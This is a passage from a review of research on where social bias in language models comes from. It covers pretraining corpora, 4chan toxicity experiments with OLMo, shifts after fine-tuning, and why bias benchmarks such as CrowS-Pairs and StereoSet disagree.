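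Comparisons of larger models are less encouraging. Yahia and colleagues examined 25 models of 1 billion parameters that differed only in their pretraining data. Removing Reddit from the corpus brought the gender scores closer to the ideal on both benchmarks but moved the race scores in opposite directions. Keeping only the tenth of documents that a quality classifier ranked highest raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 points for another.

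Many of these differences may be due to chance. Yahia and colleagues also compared ten copies of a smaller model that differed only in their random starting point. Their overall StereoSet scores had a standard deviation of 0.84 points, so five such copies would typically span about 2 points. The scores of the five mixtures of two corpora that they tested spanned 2.5 points, from 61.0 to 63.5, in no consistent order. Scores for single types of bias varied far more between copies, with the CrowS-Pairs score for physical appearance varying by 19 points. A developer who trains one model on filtered text and one on unfiltered text could easily mistake random variation for an effect of filtering.

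Toxicity is a different kind of bias, but researchers have altered it more directly in training data. Filtering out toxic text can make a model worse at recognising toxicity, and Shayne Longpre and colleagues found in 2023 that it also hurt most types of question answering. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added toxic text instead. They pretrained versions of OLMo 1B on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The posts made up 0% to 25% of the total.

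The more 4chan text a model was trained on, the more toxic its output was. But models trained on more of it were also better at detecting toxicity, and their internal activity separated toxic from harmless text more clearly. Li and colleagues used this separation to shift the activity of 30 attention heads, components of the model, away from toxicity as the model generated text. With this correction, models trained on a moderate amount of 4chan text were less toxic than those trained on none.

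Anyone who judges a corpus by the finished model therefore has to consider what happens after pretraining. The study doesn't show that stereotypes in a corpus are useful, because it covers only one small model and one extreme forum, and a sentence such as "Women can't drive in the rain" may be harder to separate from ordinary text than open abuse is.

### What later training changes

Commercial chatbots go through several stages after pretraining, including training on example answers and on people's preferences between answers. If these stages removed bias, the pretraining corpus would matter less.

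Gadhia and colleagues followed OLMo 3 through its later training stages. They asked each version of the model for stories about people in 15 occupations without stating their gender. The odds that the model wrote about a woman were 2.31 times the base model's after training on example answers, 2.77 times after training on preferences, and 3.14 times after a final stage that rewards answers a program can check. If the base model had written about women half the time, the later versions would have done so 70%, 73% and 76% of the time.

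The fine-tuning data can't explain such a large shift. It has only 1.08 female words for every male word, and most of the jobs in it lean male. But the order of the jobs, from most female to most male, stayed much the same. Across the four versions, the odds of a woman were about eight times as high for a secretary as for an artist, and less than a hundredth as high for a carpenter as for an artist.

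Thaler and colleagues found something similar in the first OLMo. After training on preferences, the model over-represented women in most occupations. Its average distance from an equal split was 0.25, the same as Dolma's, even though the imbalance had mostly reversed. Manual jobs still had the fewest women. In both studies, the base and later versions received differently worded prompts, which may account for part of the shift.

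Yahia and colleagues tested whether the later model still uses the associations it learned in pretraining. They disrupted the words naming the group in a sentence, which weakened the model's preference for the stereotype, and then restored the original activity at one point in the network to see how much of the preference returned. Activity from the base model restored the preference about as well as the later model's own activity did. This suggests that later training keeps the association and mostly adjusts its strength. The preference for stereotypes about professions, for example, became 14% stronger in OLMo 2 and 9% weaker in Llama 3.2.

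Pretraining was also hard to override in other experiments. *Aligning to What?* (2025) translated almost 75,000 examples of preference data into African American English and trained models on them, but the biases from pretraining largely remained. *Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses* (2025) tested a version of Llama 2 with additional pretraining in Basque, which has no grammatical gender. Its job recommendations were still strongly gendered, and in one setting they were up to four times as far from an even distribution as those of Llama 2. The model was first trained on English text and was prompted in English, so this is weak evidence about Basque, but it shows that adding text with less gender marking doesn't reliably fix the bias.

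The strongest design for separating the effects of pretraining data and instruction data is to swap them between models. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) did this with OLMo and T5, which differ in both. According to Yahia and colleagues, the study found that the biases came mainly from pretraining. These biases were errors of reasoning, such as accepting a bad argument because its conclusion is believable, so researchers would need to repeat the experiment to find out whether the same is true of social stereotypes.

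*StereoTales* found that models from different companies share many harmful stereotypes, which is consistent with the models learning them from web text. But the companies also use similar methods after pretraining, so the overlap alone doesn't show where the stereotypes came from.

### Tests that disagree

The last step, from less biased data to a less biased model, may be the weakest. In the fine-tuning experiment, neutralised text improved Llama 3.1 8B's score on RedditBias, left its CrowS-Pairs score unchanged and made its BBQ score worse. A team that used only one of these tests could have reported a success, no effect or a failure, depending on which test it chose.

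The tests disagree partly because they measure different things. A model that assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence won't necessarily write an insult or give a biased answer. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) explains that a model may have an association without using it, for example when the question contains better evidence. It cites a 2021 comparison by Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, who examined hundreds of trained models and found no reliable correlation between bias inside a model and bias in how it performs tasks.

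Görge and colleagues cite a related 2023 finding that data changes such as counterfactual augmentation often hid a model's bias instead of removing it, and had little effect after the model was fine-tuned for a task. A better score on CrowS-Pairs is therefore weak evidence that a model will treat job applicants more fairly. *Textual Entailment is not a Better Bias Metric than Token Probability* (2025) gives the same warning about tests based on sentence probabilities in general, though its title suggests that at least one alternative, textual entailment, is no better.

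Bias scores also depend on how the test data is built. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2025) compared the two best-known tests of gender stereotypes. Balancing the test data raised one BERT model's score on one test from 57.6 to 64.3, a bigger change than most debiasing methods produce. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found that RedditBias and CrowS-Pairs agree when the model has to compare groups, but in only a few cases when it considers one group at a time.

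Even when tests agree that a model is less biased, they may be wrong. A model that knows no English would score about 0.5 on CrowS-Pairs, the supposed ideal, because it would choose at random. Researchers need to report a measure of general ability with any bias result, as Görge and colleagues and Trhlik and colleagues both do.

### Which explanation fits best?

Görge and colleagues offer several reasons for their mixed results, including the small amount of fine-tuning text. Trhlik and colleagues put Llama 3's training text at about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 800,000 times as much as the fine-tuning set. Yet fine-tuning on that small set changed the gender of most completions about engineers and mechanics in the two smaller models and reduced HellaSwag accuracy in both Llama models. Too little text therefore can't be the whole explanation, although more text might have weakened the stereotypes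 that remained.

Later safety training can't explain the Llama results, because the experiment used the base versions, which hadn't been through it. It does matter for how well anyone can predict a finished chatbot's behaviour from its corpus. The OLMo studies suggest that the corpus is a poor guide to the share of women in a chatbot's stories, but it seems to be a much better guide to which jobs the chatbot gives to women.

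The explanation that best fits the evidence is that models learn bias in pretraining. It explains why the stereotype about nurses survived fine-tuning, why the order of jobs in OLMo stayed stable, and why the effect was clearer when Trhlik and colleagues changed the text before training began. Unreliable tests explain why the standard benchmarks showed so little of the change that the occupation test detected.

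A more decisive experiment would pretrain the same model on four versions of the text: one unchanged, one with only the stereotypes removed, one with only the labels balanced, and one with the same number of random deletions. With perhaps five random starting points for each version, that makes 20 runs. With Trhlik and colleagues' small model, these would take about 600 GPU-hours in total, only slightly more than one pretraining run of the original BERT.
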